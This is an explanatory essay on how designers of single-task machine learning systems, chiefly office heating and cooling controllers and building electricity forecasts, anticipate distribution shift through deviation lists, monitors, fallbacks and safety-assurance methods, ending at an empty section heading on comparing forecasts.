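# How designers of single-task machine learning systems prepare for conditions they did not model

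## What it means to foresee a condition that was not modelled

A single-task, or narrow, machine learning system produces one kind of output for one purpose, such as setting the cooling in an office building or warning nurses that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A general-purpose system, such as the language model behind a chatbot, serves many tasks that its producer does not list in advance. Both kinds learn from records of past conditions and then operate in a world that keeps changing. An outlier condition is a state of the world, lasting or brief, that was absent from those records or very rare in them. Producers of single-task systems can prepare for outlier conditions before they know which ones will occur, but they first have to be clear about what they are trying to foresee.

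*Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Wang and Dong, 2025) describes a controller that ran the heating and air conditioning of a student office in Syracuse, New York, which held up to ten people. The controller combined a learned thermal model with a learned control agent. The thermal model's inputs were the room temperature, the heating or cooling power, the weather, the number of people and the time of day, and its output was the room temperature 15 minutes later. The agent chose how much air to supply, at what temperature, and how much of it to draw from outdoors. It learned by reinforcement learning, which means it tried actions and received a numerical score for the results, in this case for comfort and low energy use. It practised inside the thermal model because exploration in an occupied building is costly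 (*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, 2026).

Then the use of the room changed. The students moved out after April 2024, and from January 2025 the researchers used heat lamps to stand in for the warmth of their bodies and equipment. The training data, meaning the records from which the thermal model had learned, came from before 15 January. On 11 February the system kept cooling the room although the temperature had not reached its upper limit. The lamps gave off less heat than the old data implied, so the model overestimated how warm the room would get. The researchers retrained both parts on about a month of new data, and a different fault appeared. The afternoon of 11 March was much warmer outdoors than anything in that month. The room rose above its limit, and the agent shut the cooling off. Retraining the agent on all the historical data cured this. (The trial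 as a whole went well: Jiang and colleagues report a cut of about 31 percent in the load on the heating and cooling coils.)

Both faults stem from assuming, as developers of learning systems commonly do, that the data in training, testing and use all come from the same distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the usual name for this, the closed-world assumption. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Continual learning shortens the time during which a shift causes problems, but does not eliminate it. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, 2026) presents a controller that uses no simulator and learns on the device from the building's own data, training every night. On the first day of a change, such a controller still runs on what it learned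 up to the night before.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome that the model has to predict. The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome, and it splits into two factors:

P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x)

P stands for the training conditions and Q for the conditions in use. P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) describes how likely each outcome is given the input. A predictive model in effect estimates P(y|x), and its estimates tend to be good where P(x) is high, because most of the training examples lie there. The definitions below follow *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), which states what changes and what stays fixed in each shift.

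In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes, so Q(x) ≠ P(x), but the relationship between inputs and outputs stays the same, so Q(y|x) = P(y|x). The warm afternoon of 11 March is an example if y is the right cooling setting. The agent's last month of data contained no such weather, but the right response to a hot room had not changed. A perfect estimate of P(y|x) would stay accurate under covariate shift, but real estimates are poor where examples are few.

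In **concept shift**, the same inputs lead to a different outcome than before. In its pure form, Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x) while Q(x) = P(x). With the lamps in place, for example, the same weather, hour and airflow produced a cooler room than before. Checks that look only at inputs cannot detect pure concept shift, because the input distribution has not changed. Adding more old examples does not help, because they are now misleading.

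In **label shift**, the frequency of each label changes, so Q(y) ≠ P(y), but the inputs that go with each label do not, so Q(x|y) = P(x|y). Describing it requires the second way of splitting the joint distribution, P(x,y) = P(x|y) P(y), which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives alongside the first. Suppose a model judges from carbon dioxide readings whether a meeting room is occupied, and one middling reading is twice as common in occupied rooms as in empty ones. If half the rooms are occupied, that reading means a two-in-three chance that someone is inside. If the firm then moves to home working and only one room in ten is occupied, the same reading means a chance of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18 percent, even though people breathe as before. A model that still assumes half the rooms are occupied will ventilate many empty ones.

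In that last example P(y|x) also changed, from 67 to 18 percent, so the names overlap unless one says what stayed fixed. Some authors use "concept shift" for any change in P(y|x). *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) finds that, under its assumptions, no one can distinguish covariate shift from label shift using data alone. A designer also has to know something about how the data arise, for instance that people cause the carbon dioxide and not the other way round.

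### When no sensor records what changed

Many building models have no input for the people inside. In *Adapting to Change*, Raisch, Langtry and colleagues (2025) simulated single-family houses in Central Europe and predicted indoor temperature from past indoor temperature, outdoor temperature, direct and diffuse sunlight and the heating signal. When a new household moved in, with different window and thermostat habits, the walls and the weather stayed the same. They classify the move as concept drift (another name for concept shift) because the model has no variable that represents the household.

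The algebra is short. Let u be the unmeasured cause, here whether the office is full or empty. Then

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,u) P(u|x), summing over the values of u.

Suppose that at 2 p.m., for given sun, outdoor temperature and airflow, a full office warms by 1 °C in an hour and an empty one stays at the same temperature. If the office was full on nine in ten such days during training, the model's best single prediction is a rise of 0.9 °C. If the office is later empty on nine such days in ten, the true average rise is 0.1 °C. The physics, P(y|x,u), has not changed, but the mix of full and empty days has. Because the model leaves out occupancy, u, the relationship it learned, P(y|x), no longer holds.

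*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a hidden variable u influences both x and y, a change in its distribution can produce covariate, label and concept shift at once, even though P(x,y|u) stays the same. In the paper's illustration, y rises with x within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data has a negative slope. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover, so a change in the share of severe cases can change the observed link between treatment and recovery, even though the treatment works as well as before.

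Barboza and colleagues add that changes with different origins can look identical in P(x,y) but require different responses. An office's heating pattern may change because the building is empty for two weeks or because it has new insulation. New insulation makes the old data obsolete, but after a two-week absence the old data become accurate again, and a model retrained on the empty weeks will be wrong when everyone returns.

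Designers can address this by measuring u or a variable correlated with it. Reddy and colleagues find that such proxies improve predictions under hidden shifts. If the inputs include a head count, an empty office becomes an unusual value of x, so what looked like concept shift becomes covariate shift, which a check on inputs may detect. But the Syracuse office already had a people-counting sensor, and a head count carries no information about the heat of a lamp.

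### Cause, deviation and effect

When people say "nobody could have foreseen it", they may mean the cause, the deviation or the effect. The cause is the event that starts the trouble. The deviation is a departure from one stated assumption of the design, whatever its cause. The effect is what follows for the building and the people in it. *Continually learning out-of-distribution spatiotemporal data for robust energy forecasting* (2023) describes how COVID-19 disrupted occupancy patterns and made the energy use of buildings harder to forecast. The pandemic was the cause, and the empty buildings were the deviation. The effect might be chilled air for vacant rooms, or stale air for the few people who still come in, if the controller has learned to cut the fresh air when the rooms give off little heat.

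It would be harsh to blame the designer of an office controller in 2018 for leaving out a pandemic, but the designer could have foreseen an empty office on a Tuesday. Doing so doesn't require thinking of transport strikes, burst pipes, snow or expiring leases, because the design already assumes that a certain number of people will be in certain rooms at certain hours. That assumption can fail in only a handful of ways. There can be more people than planned, or fewer, or they can come at other times or sit elsewhere. The possible causes are far more numerous, but many of them lead to the same deviation, and the deviation mostly determines what the controller should do.

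A list of conditions that were not modelled should include both increases and decreases in the outcome. In simulations by Raisch and colleagues, a change of household raised the yearly energy use of some houses and lowered that of others.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reaches a similar position from the side of data collection. Gathering novel inputs in advance is paradoxical, since engineers who have them will usually train on them, and then they are no longer novel. Designers can nonetheless specify "dimensions of variability" and collect or synthesise data along each. Something like this already happens with buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* cites a test in which Brandi and colleagues ran a trained heating agent through four scenarios that varied the weather, the occupancy patterns and the required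 indoor temperature; the agent saved 5 to 12 percent of heating energy. No scenario needed a story about why the occupants had changed their habits. (Process engineers have a routine for working through such departures one at a time, and it transfers to learning systems.)

The more serious of the two weaknesses in this approach is that a list of deviations covers only the assumptions someone thought to state. For example, designers can easily fail to state that the heat in a room comes from people and their equipment until someone brings in the lamps. The National Academies acknowledge the same problem in machine learning generally, noting that claims that a system will detect novelty assume the training data vary in every way that will matter, which nobody can check before deployment.

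Causes do carry some information. A pandemic empties a building's rooms and may also increase the demand for outdoor air, and a designer who treats each deviation separately can miss the combination. Knowing the cause also helps the designer estimate how long the deviation will last, and so decide whether to retrain. I think these are reasons to examine combinations of deviations and to let a person enter the cause once it is known, but not to start from causes.

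### The operational design domain, monitors and fallbacks

Engineers use an operational design domain, or ODD, to specify the conditions under which a system should work. The term comes from automated driving, where it covers factors such as roads, weather and time of day. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) note in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency extends it to any AI-based system. An ODD for the Syracuse office might allow the full range of local weather and up to ten people, and exclude any large heat source other than people and office equipment. These ranges are easier to specify than the dependencies between parameters, which Christensen and colleagues say are often almost impossible to define beforehand. This is one reason written ODDs tend to be incomplete.

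An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those in the training data. People write the operational design domain (ODD) separately, so an input can be OOD but within the ODD, or outside the ODD but similar to the training data. The warm afternoon of 11 March was OOD for an agent with a month of winter data, yet any sensible ODD for an office in Syracuse includes warm afternoons. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare European road sign that appears in only a few training images for a car built for Europe.

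The reverse case is more awkward, because the lamps would take conditions outside the ODD sketched above while the thermometer, airflow meter and weather station all gave ordinary readings. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes the same problem in aircraft. Warm air lowers the Mach number (speed relative to that of sound), and the model then receives an input that is wrong for the situation but looks normal, because too few parameters define the ODD. Christensen and colleagues, however, use "OOD" for samples outside the ODD itself, which obscures both this case and its reverse.

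A monitor is a separate check that tracks inputs, outputs or results while the system runs, and signals when people should not rely on the model. The faults it can catch depend on what it tracks. On 11 March, a simple check on results would have been enough, because the room was too hot and the cooling was off. On 11 February, the same check would have missed the fault, because the room was being cooled needlessly but was not too hot. Catching that fault requires comparing predicted with measured temperature. A monitor on the ODD can also stop the system from operating outside it, but the National Academies point out that such a detector relies on sensors, and often on learned components, that make errors themselves. Detecting OOD inputs is a technical field in itself, especially for camera images.

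A fallback is the simpler or safer behaviour that takes over when a monitor signals or a person intervenes. In Syracuse the natural candidate is the conventional rule-based control that the researchers compared with their agent. It is set to keep the room between 21.7 and 24 °C from six in the morning to six in the evening, whether or not anyone is there. Those rules waste energy in an emptied office, and on ordinary days they did worse than the learned controller, averaging 1.04 degree-hours a day outside the comfort range against 0.07. But they do not depend on a month of winter data, and they call for cooling when the room is too hot.

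## Listing deviations in advance for an office heating and cooling controller

Chemical engineers look for departures from a design before anyone builds the plant, using a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, calls it probably the most widely used technique for identifying hazards in the process industry. In the procedure described in the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), a team of about five to eight people, including design engineers and plant operators, goes through the drawings one pipe at a time. The designer explains what the pipe is for. The leader then goes through guide words such as "more", and for each one the team asks what could cause, say, more flow in the pipe, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. The team uses the meeting to find problems and leaves most of the solutions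 for later.

The same routine works on a learned controller if the team goes through the controller's assumptions one at a time, rather than pipes. The following exercise uses an imaginary office and round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The task, and what the records held constant

The office has two floors of 1,000 square metres each and three-metre ceilings, so it contains 6,000 cubic metres of air. About 200 people work there. Every 15 minutes, a learned controller chooses how much air to supply, at what temperature, and how much of it to draw from outdoors. On working days it must draw at least 2,000 litres of outdoor air per second, or 10 per person. At night and at weekends it may close the outdoor dampers. Real cooling controllers have many more limits on their commands. This controller's inputs are the temperature on each floor, the carbon dioxide level in the shared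 return duct, the outdoor temperature, the hour and the day of the week. It learned from two years of records.

The team first agrees on the outcomes it will not accept and states them in terms a sensor can measure, so that the monitors can check for them later. While anyone is inside, carbon dioxide should stay below 1,500 parts per million (ppm) and no floor should spend more than half an hour outside the range of 18 to 27 °C. No room should ever fall below 5 °C, since pipes near the outside walls might freeze. The building should not heat or cool an empty floor to full comfort for more than a day. This last outcome harms nobody, but the team lists it because a HAZOP covers operating difficulties as well as hazards.

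Next the team writes down what stayed the same throughout the two years. This step is easy to skip, because something that never varied leaves no trace in the data. In this office there were six such things:

- **Schedule:** people came from seven to seven on weekdays, and hardly ever at other times.
- **Tenants:** one firm occupied each floor, and both did desk work.
- **Layout:** both floors were open-plan.
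- **Sensors:** every sensor worked and stayed where the installer had put it.
- **Weather:** the outdoor temperature ranged from −9 to 34 °C.
- **Equipment:** the fans, dampers and chiller were the same ones throughout.

A data scientist working alone would probably miss several of these deviations. The New South Wales Department of Planning wants operating staff on the team for this reason. For this controller, the caretaker and the technician who fits the sensors would help more than another modeller.

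### Applying the guide words

The University of Idaho's *HAZOP* describes the central step as combining a parameter with a guide word to form a deviation. For the occupancy schedule, "no" gives an empty office on a Tuesday. "More" gives 600 people instead of 200, and "less" gives half the usual number because a tenant has left. "Reverse" gives people who are in at night and out during the day. "Early" and "late" give shifts that start at five in the morning or end at midnight. "Other than" gives a different kind of occupant, such as sleepers, who give off less heat than people at desks, or dancers, who give off more. If anyone had listed the assumption about the source of the heat, applying "other than" to it would have led to something like the lamps in Syracuse.

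Six assumptions and seven guide words make 42 pairs. Some are meaningless, such as a reversed layout, and several lead to the same deviation, so a team can review them all in a few sessions. The New South Wales Department of Planning recommends half a day per session because the work gets tedious.

For each pair, the team then asks a fixed series of questions, including whether the deviation is possible and whether it is hazardous or prevents efficient operation. The next question in the department's flow chart, "Will the operator know that there is MORE FLOW?", matters most for a learned controller. For the office controller, the equivalent question is whether any input would change, by how much, and how soon.

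The original method's guidelines let a team drop a deviation if its causes are too unlikely to be meaningful, and this rule needs changing. Under it, a team meeting in 2018 could well have dropped the possibility of an office staying empty for months. It is safer to keep every deviation that is physically possible and has an unacceptable effect, and to use likelihood only when deciding how much money to spend on it. Failure modes and effects analysis, a related method that goes through equipment failures instead of deviations, already works more like this. If a part can fail, its users look at what happens next without asking why it failed. According to the department, the method tends to miss combinations of failures because its users consider failures one at a time.

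The schedule would be reversed, for example, if the building became a night shelter for 200 people during a cold spell. At night the controller closes the outdoor dampers and lets the temperature fall to 14 °C. *Indoor Carbon Dioxide Metric Analysis Tool*, a technical note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Persily and Polidoro, 2022), gives an average of 0.0036 litres of carbon dioxide per second for a sleeping adult. In 6,000 cubic metres with no outdoor air, 200 sleepers would raise the level by about 430 ppm an hour, taking it from the outdoor level of 420 ppm to 1,500 ppm in two and a half hours. Air leaking into the building would slow this somewhat, and the cold would probably wake people before the stale air did.

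A check that compares each input with its own past range would not detect the shelter. A carbon dioxide level of 900 ppm is ordinary in this office, and so is one o'clock in the morning, but the two have never occurred together. The method of Christensen and colleagues could catch the combination. They build the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded data, using each record as an anchor point. A new condition gets a score between 0 and 1 according to how near it lies to the anchors in all parameters at once, and a condition that scores below a threshold counts as outside the domain. Because the score measures only unfamiliarity, five people working on a sunny Sunday might score as badly as 200 people sleeping in the cold, and somebody still has to trace the effects to know which case needs a fallback.

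### Eight deviations with their monitors and fallbacks

The table lists eight of the deviations found in the exercise. The time limit is how long the building can run without the fallback before the outcome becomes unacceptable.

| Deviation | Effect if nothing changes | Does an input reveal it? | Monitor | Fallback | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No people on weekdays (closure) | Wasted energy | Yes, carbon dioxide stays near the outdoor level | Carbon dioxide below 500 ppm at 11 a.m. on a working day | Frost protection and minimum outdoor air; no retraining until a person enters the cause | 1 day |
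| More people (weekend conference) | Carbon dioxide above 1,500 ppm | Yes, within minutes | Carbon dioxide above 1,200 ppm | Outdoor air to maximum, automatically | 20 minutes |
| People by night instead of by day (shelter) | Cold, stale rooms | Only the combination of hour and carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide up by 100 ppm during hours with nobody on the schedule | Weekday settings all night | 30 minutes below 18 °C |
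| Fewer people (one tenant leaves) | Empty floor at full comfort; errors in the temperature forecast | Partly, since the shared duct does not show which floor is empty | Forecast minus measured temperature, floor by floor | Simple rules on the empty floor, then retraining | 1 day |
| No valid reading (carbon dioxide sensor stuck at 600 ppm) | No extra air when a crowd arrives | No, 600 ppm looks normal | Second sensor; alarm if the two differ by 150 ppm | The higher reading; if in doubt, air for the largest permitted crowd | 20 minutes |
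| Hotter weather than in the records | Rooms above 27 °C | Yes, outdoor temperature | Weather forecast above 34 °C | Simple cooling rules that start before people arrive | Before the hot day begins |
| Other layout (new partition around a thermostat) | One small room at the right temperature and the rest too warm or too cold | No | Portable thermometer after any building work; count of complaints | Temporary sensor in the open area | 30 minutes outside 18 to 27 °C |
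| Reversed damper (wiring error during a repair) | A command for more outdoor air delivers less | Only after the command | Airflow test after every repair | Dampers opened by hand | Before people return |

The first row holds off retraining because the tenants may only be on holiday, in which case the old data will become accurate again.

The table should be read down as well as across, because a single fault can disable several rows. The monitors for closure, conference and shelter all depend on carbon dioxide readings, so a stuck sensor would disable all three, and a reversed damper would make the conference fallback do the opposite of what was intended. The New South Wales Department of Planning warns similarly about computer control in chemical plants, where the failure of one input/output card can disable several control and information channels at once. The second sensor therefore needs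 its own wiring. It also needs regular calibration. ASHRAE (2025), the American society of heating and cooling engineers, points to long-standing concerns about the accuracy of carbon dioxide measurements, which have become more common as cheaper sensors spread.

The department also advises teams to record their safeguards, even when they decide no further action is needed, so that nobody later removes one without knowing its purpose. For example, a second carbon dioxide sensor that has agreed with the first every day for five years will look like an unnecessary expense.

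### How long the conference monitor has

Suppose the manager remembers to put the building on its weekday schedule for the Saturday conference, so it draws 2,000 litres of outdoor air per second, the right amount for 200 people. Two hundred staff and early arrivals have been in the building all morning, and then another 400 people walk in.

Persily and Polidoro treat the building as one well-mixed volume of air and balance what enters against what leaves:

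V dC/dt = Q(C_out − C) + G

Here V is the volume of air, C the indoor carbon dioxide level, C_out the outdoor level, Q the flow of outdoor air and G the rate at which people breathe out carbon dioxide. If Q and G stay constant, the level tends towards G/Q above outdoors. Write x for the level above outdoors and x₀ for its value when the crowd arrives. Then

x(t) = G/Q − (G/Q − x₀) e^(−Qt/V)

and the time to reach a limit L above outdoors is

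t = (V/Q) ln[(G/Q − x₀)/(G/Q − L)]

A figure of 0.0052 litres per second for each person is slightly cautious. Persily and Polidoro calculate 0.0051 for a group of adults, half of them men and half women, in an office or a conference room. At 0.0052, 600 people produce 3.12 litres per second, and dividing by 2,000 gives a final level of 1,560 ppm above outdoors. The original 200 people had brought the level to 520 ppm above outdoors, or 940 ppm in all. The limit of 1,500 ppm lies 1,080 ppm above outdoors. V/Q is 6,000,000 litres divided by 2,000 litres per second, which is 3,000 seconds or 50 minutes. So

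t = 50 × ln(1,040/480) ≈ 39 minutes

An emission rate of 0.0051 gives 41 minutes, so the small disagreement about the rate hardly matters, and what people are doing matters much more. Persily and Polidoro give 0.0073 for adults on their feet in a lobby. If all 600 people stand around talking before the first lecture, the building passes the limit in about 20 minutes. If the manager forgets the schedule and the dampers stay closed, 600 seated people starting from fresh air pass the limit in about 35 minutes. The designer should plan for the shortest of these times, so the table allows 20 minutes rather than 39.

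Within those 20 minutes, the level has to rise far enough to stand out, the sensor has to report it, and the dampers and fans have to respond. An alarm set at 1,200 ppm is 260 ppm above the level on an ordinary full day. With the standing crowd, the level gets there in about eight and a half minutes, which leaves less than twelve for the sensor, dampers and fans. The controller decides only every 15 minutes, so a monitor that waited for its next decision could use up all the remaining time. The monitor should take a reading every minute and open the dampers directly, because a fallback that starts with phoning the caretaker on a Saturday is too slow.

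The same equation gives the outdoor air supply the fallback needs. Holding the level at 1,500 ppm takes about 2,900 litres per second for the seated crowd and 4,100 for the standing one. If the fans cannot deliver that much, the building needs a limit on how many people are inside. At 2,000 litres per second, it can hold about 415 seated people without exceeding 1,500 ppm.

These figures are approximate. Persily and Polidoro note that the one-volume model ignores differences in concentration within and between rooms. If the 600 people crowd into one part of the building, the air around them will go stale sooner than the sensor in the shared duct indicates. The limit of 1,500 ppm is also a choice. Persily and Polidoro warn against using any single concentration as a measure of air quality for all spaces. In their calculations, a conference room ventilated to the American minimum ends up 1,642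 ppm above outdoors, which is more than this office would allow, so crossing the limit is not an emergency. It means that each person is getting about 3.3 litres of outdoor air per second. *On the Development of Health-Based Ventilation Guidelines* proposes a base rate of 4 litres, which by its estimate would keep the carbon dioxide that people produce below 1,500 ppm on average.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis, AMLAS and ISO 21448

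System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), starts from commands, whereas the guide words in this exercise start from assumptions. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. For each command, they ask whether giving it or not giving it could lead to harm, and whether harm could follow if the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Then they look for how each harmful case could arise, especially ways the controller's model of the building could be wrong even though every component works.

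This catches problems that the table does not. In STPA, people who give commands also count as controllers. Suppose the manager switches the building to manual for the conference and nobody switches it back to automatic on Monday. None of the six assumptions about the building has failed, so a team that applied guide words only to those six would probably miss the problem. A team that also applied "continues too long" to the manual setting would find it.

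AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is guidance that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, which run from the scope and the safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. At each stage, the team must write down an argument for the safety of the learned component and attach the evidence. A team that follows AMLAS therefore has to address each row in the table. For days with 600 people, it either trains and tests the controller on simulated examples and keeps the results, or declares such days outside the operational design domain and shows that the monitor catches them in time. AMLAS also calls for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Data are complete if they cover the conditions that the team has specified, so they can still miss a condition that nobody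 thought of.

A team can set numerical limits on the domain by working back from the harm it wants to prevent. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a self-parking car. They start with the danger of hitting a pedestrian, use a fault tree to identify the events that could lead to it, and attach measurable conditions to each event, such as fog, lighting and speed. They then refine the limits by fitting decision trees to simulated runs. An office team could similarly simulate the controller over many pairs of head count and outdoor temperature to find where room conditions leave their allowed range. A person should review the resulting limits before anyone relies on them. For example, one rule in the paper puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the domain, but the next readmits speeds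 above about 57 km/h in the same light, fog and sun, provided that the rain stays below a certain level.

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, either because a sensor or an algorithm is not good enough for the situation or because people misuse the vehicle in a foreseeable way. It sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. In the office, an ordinary Tuesday is known and safe. A crowd of 600 with ventilation for 200 is known and unsafe, at least until there is a monitor for it. Unknown and unsafe scenarios are missing from the table, as the heat from the lamps would have been. Unknown and safe scenarios are unusual days that nobody foresaw but that the controller handles anyway.

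Listing deviations turns unknown scenarios into known ones, while monitors, fallbacks and better training make unsafe scenarios safe. Under the standard, developers aim to reduce both known and unknown unsafe scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. A list cannot show how many scenarios are still unknown, so developers need operating records to judge that.

### Estimating how often a new kind of day will occur

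There is an old way of estimating the chance of meeting something new. Alan Turing devised it during wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose that the manager sorts the 730 recorded days into kinds, such as ordinary weekdays, public holidays and days with a broken chiller, and finds 11 kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that tomorrow will be of a kind not yet in the records is

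(kinds seen once)/(days observed) = 11/730 ≈ 1.5 percent

or five to six days a year.

The records can be used to estimate the chance that tomorrow will be a kind of day they do not contain. Suppose one of the 730 days is hidden at random. The chance that its kind appears nowhere else in the records is exactly 11 in 730, because only 11 of the days are one-offs. If tomorrow comes from the same mix of days as the past two years, its chance of being a new kind is about the same.

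The estimate depends on how finely the manager sorts days into kinds. If every combination of weather and attendance is its own kind, nearly every day is new. Conditions that last several days also distort the estimate. A two-week closure happens once but adds 14 days of one kind, so it is not among the 11 kinds seen on only one day. For such conditions, it is better to count each spell once than to count its days.

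A bigger problem arises when the mix of days itself changes. On the evening before a lockdown like those of 2020, the office's estimated chance of a new kind of day would still have been 1.5 percent. The next day would have been of a new kind, and so would most of the days after it, until the manager gave "empty weekday" its own label. No amount of past data protects against this. Ten years of ordinary days would only have lowered the estimate and made the manager more confident.

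The figure is still useful as a baseline. At 1.5 percent a day, the manager should expect about 0.3 new kinds of day in 20 days. Three or more would occur by chance less than once in 200 such periods, so if that happens, a change in the building's use is the likelier explanation, and the manager should recheck the six assumptions.

### Whether such lists stop at the team's imagination

The team still has to think of the deviations itself, although the New South Wales Department of Planning says the guide words ensure that the team's questions "explore every conceivable way" in which operation could deviate from the design. The University of Idaho more or less concedes this when it says a HAZOP aims to stimulate the participants' imagination. Feltoe, writing from within the profession, lists several ways these studies fail and gives the leader the main responsibility for their quality.

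*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) provides some evidence of how much such teams miss. It reports on two workshops held on the same day about the same service, a group of London clinics for patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Each workshop had five participants with matching backgrounds, and both worked from the same diagram of tasks. The first used a healthcare version of failure modes and effects analysis. The second used the Structured What If Technique, which, like a HAZOP, prompts the team with guide words and questions about deviations. Neither was a full HAZOP. The first workshop found 72 risks and the second found 61, but only 17 of those 61 had a full match in the first list, and another 11 had a partial one. Of the 12 risks that the first workshop rated most serious and marked for further analysis, none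 had a full match in the second list, and seven had no match.

Potts and colleagues estimated the total number of risks with a method that biologists use to count animals. If the first workshop found about 37 percent of the second one's risks, it may have found about 37 percent of all risks. The first workshop listed 72, so the total would be roughly 190. The two lists together contain only about 110 different risks, so neither workshop would have found the other 80 or so. The calculation assumes that every risk is equally easy to find, which is surely false. Obvious risks tend to turn up in both lists, and that makes the estimate too low. On the other hand, an experienced team with a week to spend would presumably do better, since the second workshop lasted only two hours, compared with six for the first, none of the participants had used such methods for finding risks before, and nine of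 the ten wanted more time.

The omissions common to both workshops are more worrying than the number. Earlier investigations had found that the worst problems arose when patients passed between the clinics and other services, such as their family doctors. Both workshops largely left out these problems because the diagram covered only tasks under the clinics' control. Neither workshop mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the service takes blood samples. One group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it did not fit the structure of the exercise.

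This evidence counts against any claim that a list of deviations is complete. The problem is smaller for the office team, which has less to imagine because it starts from deviations rather than causes. But the team still relies on its list of assumptions, and the gaps in the clinic diagram were in its assumptions.

Some of the monitors do not depend on the list. The alarm at 1,200 ppm responds to the state of the air, so it goes off whether the cause is a conference, a shelter, a jammed damper or something nobody has thought of. A thermometer with a limit works the same way. The building can therefore be reasonably safe even if the list is incomplete, provided that the team has named the unacceptable outcomes, can measure them, and has left enough time to act. Outcomes are easier to think of than events because an office has far fewer possible outcomes.

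Using more than one team also helps. The National Academies recommend that several teams write the requirements for a learning system independently, and treat good agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are sound. The clinic workshops show how poor the agreement can be, but comparing lists can at least show teams how much they differ. Two teams that start from the same diagram will share its gaps, so for the office controller, each team should list its own assumptions before seeing the other's.

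Some outcomes are not measured by any sensor. Potts and colleagues advise teams to write down the issues they rule out of scope and to review them regularly. For an office, that list should include the water in the taps and showers. Legionella bacteria can grow in it when it stands still during a long closure, and none of the heating and cooling controller's inputs would reveal them.

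## Electricity forecasts for Melbourne buildings during the lockdowns

The first row of the office team's table describes a building with nobody in it on a working day. In March 2020 that happened across the centre of Melbourne, which went on to spend more days in lockdown than all but one other city in the world. Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, used electricity records from the city to compare forecasting models that stopped learning before the pandemic with models that kept learning through it. Electricity forecasts are a convenient place to study monitors because the meter soon shows how wrong each forecast was. (Hospitals often wait much longer for the true outcome.)

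### Thirteen building complexes and five periods

To protect the privacy of owners and occupants, the researchers merged neighbouring buildings into 13 "building complexes", which mix homes, offices and shops. The hourly records cover one and a half to three years. They divided the records into the time before the first lockdown, the first lockdown (23 March to 30 May 2020), the period between lockdowns, the second lockdown (2 August to 27 October) and the rest of 2020.

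The researchers trained each learned model on the first three months of a building complex's records. They then froze some models and updated others slightly after every hourly reading. Some models received only past electricity use, the hour and the day of the week. Others also received the temperature, the readings of 42 pedestrian counters around the city, or both. The pedestrian counts stood in for the number of people inside the buildings, which nobody had measured.

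Prabowo and colleagues print the full results for one complex, Building Complex 8, which used an average of 160 kWh per hour. The table shows mean absolute errors, the average size in kWh of the gap between the forecast and the meter reading, whether the forecast was too high or too low. XGBoost combines many small decision trees. N-BEATS is a neural network designed for time series, and FSNet is another that keeps learning while in use. The last row is a forecast that involves no learning and repeats the load from the same hour a week earlier.

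| Forecast for Complex 8 | Before lockdown | First lockdown | Between lockdowns | Second lockdown | Rest of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, frozen | 19.12 | 188.56 | 231.48 | 179.20 | 131.04 |
| N-BEATS, frozen | 11.71 | 87.35 | 106.98 | 83.10 | 61.62 |
| N-BEATS, updated hourly | 7.90 | 15.74 | 18.05 | 16.47 | 13.75 |
| FSNet, updated hourly, with pedestrian counts | 5.26 | 11.79 | 12.50 | 10.45 | 8.10 |
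| Copy of last week's load | 45.26 | 57.21 | 38.31 | 32.90 | 53.17 |

Before the lockdown, the frozen XGBoost model had less than half the error of the copied-week forecast, but during the lockdown it had more than three times that forecast's error. The two N-BEATS rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether the model was updated. In the first lockdown, the error was 16 kWh with updates and 87 kWh without.

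Pedestrian counts did not help the frozen XGBoost model, whose lockdown error was 191 kWh with them and 189 without. Its three months of training data covered only busy streets, so it had no examples of how empty streets affect the load. FSNet kept learning, and the counts reduced its lockdown error from 13.59 to 11.79 kWh. So a proxy for an unmeasured cause helps only if the model can learn from data in which the proxy varies. Even then, the counts improved the best forecast at only five of the 13 complexes. Arjomandi Nezhad (2022), in *Pandemic Aware Day Ahead Demand Forecasting*, reports a larger benefit for Germany's national demand, where data on pandemic policy made forecasts significantly more accurate during the pandemic.

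### A monitor that compares two forecasts

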